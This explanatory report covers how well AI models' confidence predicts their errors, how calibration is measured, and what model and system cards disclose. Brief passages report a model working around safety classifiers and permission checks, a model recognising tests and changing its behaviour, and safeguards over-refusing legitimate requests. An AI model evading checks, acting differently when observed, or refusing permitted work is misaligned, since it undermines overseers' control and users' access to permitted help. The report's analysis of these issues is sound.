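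A set also omits information that a decision may need. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a set is "underdefined". If a set contains "contract" and "memo", the lawyer can't tell whether the model assigned them equal probabilities or assigned one a much higher probability, so she can't weigh the harm of each possible mistake by how likely it is. With calibrated probabilities, she could. Developers that offer conformal sets should therefore supply these probabilities as well.

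### From display to routing rule

The size of a set can determine who handles a case. When the law firm sorts documents as "relevant" or "not relevant", its software can accept the label if the set contains only one, and send the document to a lawyer if it contains both. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) similarly uses conformal prediction to pass cases from a model to one of several experts.

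If the firm uses such a rule with 95% coverage, it should expect an error rate above 5% on the documents nobody checks. About 500 of its 10,000 sets will leave out the right label. A set with both labels always includes the right one, so if 2,000 documents get both, all 500 errors fall among the other 8,000, which is an error rate of 6.25%. To keep that rate at 2.5%, as in the earlier example of an accurate signal, the firm would need coverage of at least 98%, and more documents would go to lawyers.

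Software can also restrict a reviewer's choice to the answers in the set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which restricted choice tended to produce more accurate decisions than free choice when the model was well calibrated. The restriction does harm when the set omits the right answer and the reviewer would otherwise have chosen it.

Hedges are harder to turn into a rule because the model may word them differently each time. A developer can solve that by having the model use a few fixed phrases, each tied to a range of an underlying score. A deployer can also test the hedges it already gets. Suppose the firm checks 500 answers, and 100 of them contain a hedge such as "I'm not sure". If 30 of those 100 are wrong and only 20 of the other 400 are, the error rate is 30% for hedged answers and 5% for the rest, so the firm can send the hedged answers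 to a lawyer. If the two rates are about the same, as with the puzzle model, the hedges will affect how much readers trust an answer but won't help the firm decide which answers to send.

Shaded words alone don't provide a rule for when to check a response, because a page with ten red words may contain fewer errors than a page with none. A developer could combine the word scores into one score for the whole response, but would have to measure how well that score predicts errors. Scores for each reasoning step are more promising, since a firm could require a source for any step that scores below a threshold. Villavicencio and colleagues let each reader decide whether to check, so their experiment can't show whether a mandatory check would prevent the drop in verification they observed.

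## Measurements of how well AI models' confidence predicts their errors

Confidence displays and review rules depend on how well a model's confidence predicts its errors. On short questions, recent models' confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but the percentages are often far too high, especially on hard questions. When an AI agent works through a long task alone, its confidence is a poor guide to whether it succeeded.

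### Where confidence signals come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each token it might write next. If the law firm's model replies with a one-word label, the probability of that word can serve as the model's confidence. For a longer answer, the firm can show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of "yes" as the confidence. Researchers call this measure P(True).

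The firm can also ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is correct. It can ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree, or train a small separate model to predict errors from examples of right and wrong outputs. Another option is to let the model abstain and treat every answer the model gives as confident.

| Signal | Access the deployer needs | Extra cost | Typical failure |
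|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the developer, or downloadable weights | Almost none, or one short request for P(True) | Reflect the choice of words as well as the facts |
| Stated confidence | Any model | A few words of output | Too high on hard cases |
| Agreement across repeated answers | Any model | Several times the normal cost | Misses errors that the model repeats |
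| Trained error predictor | Labelled outputs, sometimes token probabilities too | Labelling and training, then little per output | Too few labelled examples |
| Abstention | Any model | None | The deployer can't choose the cut-off |

Models can also state their confidence using only a few values, which gives a deployer few possible cut-offs. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 older models to guess people's lifespans and say how likely each guess was to be close. Chat models gave a round number for their confidence 91% of the time. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did so 61% of the time.

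Error predictors for agents take the most work to train. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) presents one that uses features of an agent's whole run, such as how uncertain its early steps were. The predictor worked on new tasks without retraining, but every training example requires a complete run and someone to judge the result.

*Score × Decoder* (2026) explains that a score can correctly rank several candidate answers to the same question without being comparable between questions. A firm that applies one cut-off to 10,000 documents needs a score that is comparable across all of them.

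### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in bin *k*, and *N* is the total.

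Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions. It assigns 95% confidence to 600 answers, of which 540 (90%) are right, and 70% confidence to the other 400, of which 200 (50%) are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

Another model also gets 740 of the 1,000 right but states 74% confidence in every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence has no resolution because it is the same for right and wrong answers. The first model's confidence is therefore more useful, despite its worse ECE.

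In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex review code changes written by the same model, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.42. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated confidence to observed success, reduced the ECE to 0.01. But the AUROC, the pairwise score that Steyvers and colleagues used, stayed at 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise an ECE of 0.01 even though the confidence scores barely help anyone find the failures.

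ECE also depends on the size of the test and the choice of bins, which is one reason *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports AUROC. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 100 questions, with its confidence spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.1. A developer that publishes an ECE should also publish the number of answers in each bin and a ranking measure such as AUROC.

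### Error rate against share answered

A deployer often needs a simpler table that shows the error rate from accepting only the most confident outputs. To build one, the developer sorts its test outputs by confidence and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. For the law firm's accurate signal, the table has two rows. Accepting the most confident 80% of labels gives a 2.5% error rate, and accepting all of them gives 10%.

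*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four small open models, each saved at three stages of training, on 500 short factual questions. It converted P(True) into an estimated chance that an answer was right and accepted only answers whose estimate was above a chosen threshold. The table gives averages over the 12 versions.

| Minimum chance of being right | Share answered | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong answers per 10,000 questions |
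|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 53% | about 5,300 |
| 50% | 46% | 29% | about 1,300 |
| 75% | 17% | 18% | about 300 |
| 90% | 4% | 11% | about 40 |

Leading models would do much better on these questions, but the table shows what a deployer gives up for each reduction in errors. The last row is less certain than the others because it covers only about 20 answers per version.

Abstention gives a deployer only one row of such a table. When Moon told the models to reply with either an answer or "I abstain", they answered 7% to 9% of the questions and got 81% to 84% of those right, whatever threshold the prompt stated. Selecting equally few questions by P(True) did not clearly improve accuracy. The main advantage of P(True) was that the deployer could choose to have the models answer more questions.

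### Hard questions and different subjects

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale AI, which runs its leaderboard, compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy, using a version of calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps. In results from February 2026, reproduced in the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error of 50 points, Claude Opus 4.6 had 34% and 46 points, and GPT-5 Pro had 32% and 49 points. A model that was right 46% of the time and always claimed to be 96% sure would also have an error of 50 points. Faulty answer keys may account for part of the measured calibration error, since one investigation suggested that about 30% of the test's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

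Two of those models did much better on another test, which shows that the quality of a model's confidence scores can differ greatly between sets of questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%.

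Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, had by far the worst score, at 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%.

Calibration also varied by type of question. Most models were accurate and well calibrated on calculations. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the exact words of well-known books. The best models were somewhat underconfident on questions whose answers they could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. They stated 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that.

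Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern across six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, but the gap depended on difficulty. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they were right 59% of the time, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. When models had to guess a lifespan to within one year, their average confidence was 34%, but their real chance of being right was about 10%. Confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder, so a deployer whose cases are harder than the developer's test questions should expect more overconfidence than the developer measured.

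Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved nine (10%). Letting the model choose the problems probably made it look more overconfident, because the problems it rates most highly will tend to be ones it has overrated.

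The ranking was still useful. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems (24%) to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70 (7%). The ranking's AUROC was 71%, though with only nine successes the true value could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. A mathematician could reasonably use these scores to decide which problem to try first, but shouldn't expect to solve most of them.

### Long answers and agent tasks

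Most of these tests use short answers that a grader can mark right or wrong, so they don't show whether a model can identify the doubtful claims in a ten-page summary. Answers based on retrieved documents, which many business assistants give, are a little closer to that case. For one such system, *CalibraRL* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.318, with many wrong answers above 80% confidence.

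Kaddour and colleagues studied much longer outputs. Three models each attempted 100 programming tasks whose solutions averaged 107 lines of code across about four files. Before each attempt, a separate copy of the model inspected the code and estimated the chance of success. Another copy made an estimate after reading the finished change.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC beforehand | AUROC afterwards |
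|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

None of the estimates made afterwards was clearly better than guessing. Reading the finished change seemed to make the ranking slightly worse, perhaps because plausible code raises confidence, but the samples were too small to be sure. Confidence usually fell while an agent was working, by about the same amount whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. Agreement between models wasn't a good sign of accuracy either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

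Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the change was correct, lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's estimates fell by the same amount for good and bad changes, so rescaling them would have had the same effect at no extra cost. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for bad changes, which would be a real improvement if a larger test showed the same result.

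Training can improve how well an agent's confidence predicts its failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched the outcome of its task. In a simulated environment, the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss of success. The agent learned to recognise tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its stated confidence would therefore be more useful to a deployer for deciding which tasks to give the agent than for deciding which finished results to check.

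### What later training does to confidence

In 2023 OpenAI published plots, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints, comparing GPT-4's token probabilities for answers to multiple-choice questions with its accuracy. The probabilities closely matched accuracy before reinforcement learning, the stage at which a developer rewards a model for preferred responses, and much less closely afterwards.

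A model's probabilities start out well calibrated because its first stage of training, on a huge body of text, rewards accurate probabilities. If a group of probabilities is consistently too high or too low, this training tends to correct it. Reinforcement learning optimizes for other goals and can push the probabilities away from observed frequencies.

More recent evidence suggests that the damage is often easy to repair. Moon compared his four models before and after training on preferred answers. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. But after he rescaled each version's probabilities with a single number, both versions had nearly the same calibration error and AUROC. In these small models, the training made the probabilities too extreme, but they still separated correct answers from incorrect ones about as well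 as before.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, attributes another part of the problem to benchmarks. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing, and developers who compete on these scores end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

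They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. The law firm that should check any label with more than a 5% chance of error has a threshold of 95% and a penalty of 19.

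Some benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience, already penalise wrong answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that these penalties aren't enough without abstention rates for each type of problem. A model can abstain often and still decline the wrong questions.

Other researchers attribute hallucination to different causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, and a separate argument that training on human ratings rewards answers people like to hear. The proof defines hallucination as any departure from the true answer, which presumably includes "I don't know", so it probably doesn't show that false statements are unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid them by answering only the questions it has in a database. The argument about human ratings is a more serious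 objection, because better benchmarks would not change what raters prefer.

Moon's results cast doubt on whether models follow a stated threshold. When Moon instructed models to answer or abstain, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Even when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold barely affected their choice. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that never answers.

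This doesn't refute the argument about incentives, because developers hadn't trained most of these models under such scoring. But it means a deployer can't tell a model to "answer only if you are 95% sure" and assume that 95% of its answers will be right. Kalai and colleagues also concede that the ideal penalty depends on the application and the users.

### What developers let deployers see

Many deployers can't get token probabilities from the leading closed models. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter. According to a post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked token probabilities since the first one, o1-preview. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message customers can expect if they request token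 probabilities from GPT-5 models, which states that these "are not supported with reasoning models".

Turning reasoning off is a partial workaround. In the January 2026 forum report *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a customer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels received token probabilities after doing this. The probabilities came back empty when the customer also required a fixed output format, which many firms would want for their labels. Turning reasoning off may also make the labels less accurate. These are customers' reports about GPT-5 models, so a deployer using GPT-6.2 Astra should send a test request before relying on either result.

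Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply to Jiri_Podivin's question said that Gemini did not yet support token probabilities through a similar compatibility layer. Both statements apply only to these compatibility layers, not to the companies' own interfaces. Neither page offers a tested probability that an answer is correct, which would be more useful to most deployers than raw token probabilities.

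A deployer that runs a model with downloadable weights can read every token probability. With a closed model, it may have to rely on stated confidence, repeated answers or an error predictor of its own. The deployer can also state the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in its instructions. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this method because it requires no change to the model. Given Moon's results, the deployer should test whether the model responds to the stated payoffs.

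### Recalibrating on the deployer's own cases

If a model's confidence percentages don't match its accuracy, a deployer can correct them, as weather forecasters do, using the accuracy observed on the deployer's own work. The law firm would have an expert label a random sample of documents, then run the model on the same documents and record its confidence in each label. With enough data, the firm can fit a curve that converts each confidence level into an estimate of accuracy while keeping the levels in the same order.

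A few hundred labelled cases can be enough to recalibrate a model's confidence. Moon tested this with one model, giving one point for a right answer, deducting three for a wrong one and scoring abstentions as zero, so that answering was worthwhile only if the model was more than 75% likely to be right. Using raw P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct, it averaged −0.89 points per question. Recalibrating with 100 labelled questions raised the average to −0.04, still slightly worse than never answering. With 200 labels it reached +0.02, and with 2,540 only +0.04.

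Stricter thresholds require more labels, because errors are rarer among the outputs that matter. Suppose the firm wants to confirm that its most confident labels have an error rate below 5%, and the true rate is 2.5%. It should expect about 10 errors in 400 of those labels, which would give a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 4.5%. With 100 labels, the firm usually couldn't rule out 5%.

The labelled cases must resemble the ones the model will be used on. When Moon recalibrated models on general trivia and then tested them on questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, they answered too many questions at the 75% threshold and did worse than if they had never answered. The reverse switch made them answer too few, which did less harm.

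A model update can undo recalibration even if accuracy stays the same. In Moon's comparison, one stage of training raised confidence by about nine points more than it raised accuracy. Suppose the firm accepts labels above 95% because the old version was almost always correct at that level. If the new version gives 97% to labels that used to get 88%, the firm will start accepting doubtful labels without changing its rule.

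Smaller changes, such as an added line in the prompt, can also affect how often a model answers. Moon trained one model to abstain, and at a threshold of 75% it answered 1% of questions. When he added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 93%. Deployers should therefore repeat their tests when they edit their instructions, as well as when the developer changes the model.

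Repeating the test can be cheap if the firm keeps its labelled sample. The expert's judgement of whether a document is relevant doesn't depend on which model reads it, so the firm only has to run the new version on the same documents and fit the curve again. But a deployer that uses a model to write summaries has to pay someone to grade the new summaries. Developers can help deployers avoid discovering such changes by accident by announcing each update in advance, keeping the old version available while customers retest, and publishing how the new version's confidence differs on a fixed set of cases.

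## What model cards and system cards report, and what the law requires

Until a firm tests a model on its own documents, it relies mostly on the documentation the developer publishes with the model. Developers largely decide what to include, and European Union law limits their choice less than one might expect.

### The 2019 proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model card, a one- or two-page record of a model's intended uses, its test results and the conditions under which it was tested. The researchers, most of them at Google, wanted every released model to come with one.

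"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that developers report more than an overall error rate. They would give separate results for each relevant group of people, for combinations of groups, and for different equipment and surroundings (such as cameras and lighting). They would also state the threshold at which a model's score turns into a decision, give a measure of variation, such as a confidence interval, and explain how they calculated it.

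For models that sort cases into two classes, the proposal lists four error rates. The detector of privileged documents flags 10% of ordinary documents (the false positive rate) and misses 10% of privileged ones (the false negative rate). But 84% of its flags are wrong (the false discovery rate), and 0.2% of the documents it doesn't flag are privileged (the false omission rate). A developer who published only one of these rates could make the detector look nearly useless by choosing the false discovery rate, or nearly perfect by choosing the false omission rate.

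One sample card in the proposal covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card shows two problems that a single accuracy figure would not have revealed. The model wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than other groups, and it missed more of the real smiles among men in general.

The proposal is harder to apply to a language model because the same model may summarise contracts and write code. The relevant "groups" might be languages, document types or task lengths, and there is no agreed list.

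### What audits of model cards have found

Most cards contain much less than this. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most cards described the model's training, but fewer than one in five had anything in the sections on evaluation or limitations. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately, so developers who improve their documentation may benefit slightly from more downloads.

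Cards that report performance often leave out what affects it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines. All ten described the quality of the data, the training process or the results. But descriptions of the factors that influence accuracy were scarce, although the 2019 proposal for model cards has a section for them. Five of the ten cards came from a list that earlier studies had praised, so the sample was probably better than average.

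*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 498 (99.6%) had a card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields.

These counts are generous because much of the analysis looked for safety-related words. The analysis counted 288 cards as covering information security, but a card could qualify by using one word from a list. Chae and colleagues report that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content. Such a disclaimer doesn't name a test, a failure the developer saw, or the conditions under which the model performs worse.

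Documentation varied by developer but had almost no relation to how often a model was downloaded. Cards from Meta and Google used many safety-related terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models, nearly a fifth of the 500, used few.

An earlier audit seems to contradict that last result. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) studied 500 models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked each card for 39 items of information, and the more popular models had clearly fuller cards (a correlation of about 0.6). The results probably differ because Chae and colleagues looked only at very popular models, whereas Kadasi and colleagues' list ranged from widely used models to ones almost nobody had downloaded. Popularity may help distinguish maintained models from abandoned ones, but not show which of the most popular models are well documented.

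Kadasi and colleagues also ran their own tests of the models. About 60% of the cards reported no score. Of the models whose cards did report one, about 88% scored lower in these tests than on their cards, and the researchers conclude that the developers overstated performance.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because hardly any cards identified the test data and the researchers had to substitute well-known datasets from similar fields. A model could score 90% on one company's product reviews and 75% on another's because its training set was narrow, even if its card was accurate. However, some of the models had been trained on text in the researchers' data, which would have raised those models' scores.

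The drop was much larger on new data. The average reported score was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, but the average on 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly about politics, was 0.41. The people who labelled the comments often disagreed with each other, so no model could have scored close to 1. The published score is too optimistic for a deployer's own work whether the cause is exaggeration or a change of material.

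For 23% of the models, the output was a code such as "Label0", and the card did not explain which code meant "positive".

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the index added new indicators and companies. In that edition, IBM scored 95 and two companies scored 14. Many of the indicators concern training data, computing power and how people use the models, so a company could earn a respectable score and still publish error rates that a deployer such as a law firm can't use.

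### Current system cards

The leading developers, unlike the hobbyists on Hugging Face, publish too much documentation. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or two hours of reading. A firm choosing between three suppliers could read all three system cards in a working day but would still struggle to compare them. Campsie and colleagues found that developers often run different tests, and even when they run the same test, the version, tools or settings may differ.

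The relevant results can also be far apart within one document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. It reports factual errors under "alignment" on page 122, a test of legal work on page 192, and results by language starting on page 199.

Its summary reports that on factual questions without access to search, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but "within error bars". This is more informative than saying the model is "more accurate", but a net score can barely change while errors rise. In an invented example, a model that went from 60% right and 20% wrong to 68% right and 29% wrong would lose only one point of net score (right minus wrong), but a firm relying on its answers would have to deal with 45% more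 errors. A deployer more concerned about wrong answers than unanswered questions should therefore look for the share of wrong answers.

The denominator matters even more for another figure in the summary. Anthropic monitored internal use of the model and found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during one task. If a task takes 200 completions, a rate just under 0.01% could affect almost 2% of tasks. The figure also includes only the cases that monitoring caught.

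OpenAI has reported factual errors in a form closer to what deployers need. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The test used prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the answers.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
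|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine summarises this as a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30% to 40%. The table gives four possible figures for the drop, from 21% (responses, compared with GPT-5) to 47% (claims, compared with GPT-5.1). GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so GPT-5.2 looks better when compared with GPT-5.1, its immediate predecessor, than with GPT-5. Deployers can see this if the developer publishes results for several earlier versions.

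The figures for GPT-5 also differ from the 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses that OpenAI reported around that model's release. In the later test, the rate per claim was a quarter as high, while the rate per response was one and a half times as high. The model was the same, so the prompts, the grader or the definitions must have changed. A deployer comparing the old 4.5% for GPT-5 with the new 0.8% for GPT-5.2 would conclude that errors had fallen by more than 80%, but the drop between the two models in the later test was 27%.

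Other documents use other denominators. Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro reports that the model answered 72.1% of the questions in a factual test correctly. The other 27.9% could all be wrong answers, or all refusals to guess. On errors in actual use, the card notes only that the model, like others, may hallucinate. OpenAI's August 2025 card for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, reports that the model answered 16.8% of questions in a similar test correctly and 78.2% wrongly, so it declined about 5%. OpenAI calls the 78.2% a "hallucination rate", but Artificial Analysis' measure of the same name leaves correct answers out of the denominator, which would put this model at 94%.

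The table shows how reporting differs across these four documents. It can't be used to rank the models, because the documents span 13 months in which models changed a great deal.

| Model and date | Error measure | Share of what | Earlier model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Right answers minus wrong ones | Factual questions without search | Mythos 5: slightly higher, within error bars |
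| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 0.8% wrong; 5.8% with a major error | Claims; responses to realistic prompts | GPT-5.1 Thinking: 1.5%; 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 72.1% right | All questions in a factual test | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 54.5% right |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 78.2% wrong, 16.8% right | All questions in a similar test | o4-mini: 75.0% wrong, 23.4% right |

### Comparators, conditions and corrections

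Developers mostly compare a new model with their own earlier models and with rivals. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the announcement of a newer model, lists the model's scores beside those of four others. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of a test of operating a computer, 74.2% on very hard academic questions and 41.3% on an index of remote freelance work. The spread between tasks is larger than most gaps between models, so a deployer's choice of task matters more than its choice among leading models. But a law firm can't learn from a comparison between models whether either one does better than its contract lawyers.

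Developers sometimes compare models without giving numbers. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer" than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios and refers readers to the full card for details. In its summary for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports, also without figures, that the model's safeguards block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. A biotech company would want to know whether the safeguards block one legitimate request in 50 or one in 5,000.

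A developer's test conditions may not match a deployer's setup. Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5.2 mostly come from runs with its safeguards switched on, as customers would use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that tests of the model as an agent left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Both choices are defensible, since the first estimates what customers will see and the second measures the model itself. Results also depend on the instructions the model is given. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's chat website, where Anthropic supplies safety instructions, so a deployer that writes its own instructions may see worse behaviour.

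Models may also recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, Anthropic found strong internal signs that the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema argues that the card gives little idea of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour. The problem is probably smaller for factual questions, because noticing a test can't supply an answer the model doesn't know. It could still make the model more careful during the test, and then the error rate in ordinary use would be higher than the published one.

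Calibration findings sometimes appear in sections of a card that cover other topics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a passage from the same card on an exercise that assessed the risk of biological weapons by having teams use the model for difficult biology tasks. After the exercise, Anthropic described Mythos 5.2 as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. Any company that uses the model for research would benefit from this warning, but few would look for it in a chapter on weapons. The warning also doesn't include a number that a company could use to set a rule for when to review the model's output.

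Developers also revise cards after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Two days later it corrected the model name on figures in three sections and changed the effort setting reported as Fable 5's best on one test from "max" to "high". OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3. Six days later it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and clarified which tests it had built after training. Both companies list these changes with dates at the front of the card. This is good practice, because a purchasing team that saved the first version would otherwise not know about the added caveats.

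Shorter summaries might help, but someone has to choose what goes in them. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website by Campsie and colleagues, condenses the documents for 28 models from nine developers into trading cards. The card for GPT-6 Astra prominently displays a score of 99.9 on a test of learning unfamiliar games. Most deployers would care more that the model left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes, which the card mentions in half a sentence.

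### When silence is bad news

A developer that decides what to publish can leave out its worst results. In 1981, the economists Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of a well-known argument that such omissions shouldn't fool anyone.

Suppose developers' error rates on some task are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and each developer knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. If buyers assume that a silent developer has the average rate of 10%, every developer with a lower rate will publish. Only those between 10% and 20% then stay silent, so buyers should assume 15%. Developers between 10% and 15% now gain by publishing too, and buyers should raise their estimate to 17.5%. This continues until all but the worst developers have published, so buyers can assume that a silent developer has an error rate of 20%.

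The argument is weaker if some developers haven't tested. Testing costs money, so a developer may be silent because it never measured its error rate. Suppose half of the developers haven't tested, and buyers can't tell which. A developer that has measured a rate above about 11.7% then does best to stay silent, because buyers won't know whether it has a high rate or never tested, and will estimate its rate at 11.7%. About four in ten of the developers that did test can hide their rates this way, even if buyers are perfectly rational.

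Buyers are often not suspicious enough when a seller withholds information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in pairs. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more for a higher guess. Players revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Many guessers did not fully account for this and guessed too high when they heard nothing. They became more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round, but a company that buys a model once a year gets little such practice.

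Film studios benefit from the same mistake. They sometimes don't show a film to critics before its release, usually because they expect bad reviews. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics raised its US box office takings by 10% to 30%, but that audiences were then disappointed. Shoppers made a similar mistake with salad dressing. Mathios (2000) found that before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, all the low-fat dressings carried labels and most of the fattier ones did not. Once every bottle had a label, sales of the fattiest dressings fell. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, they would have learned little from the labels.

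Filmgoers and shoppers have less at stake than a firm that signs a year's contract, and professional buyers can ask for the missing figure, but only if they notice that it is missing. Most of the patients who read a leaflet without a comparison rate did not notice that it was missing.

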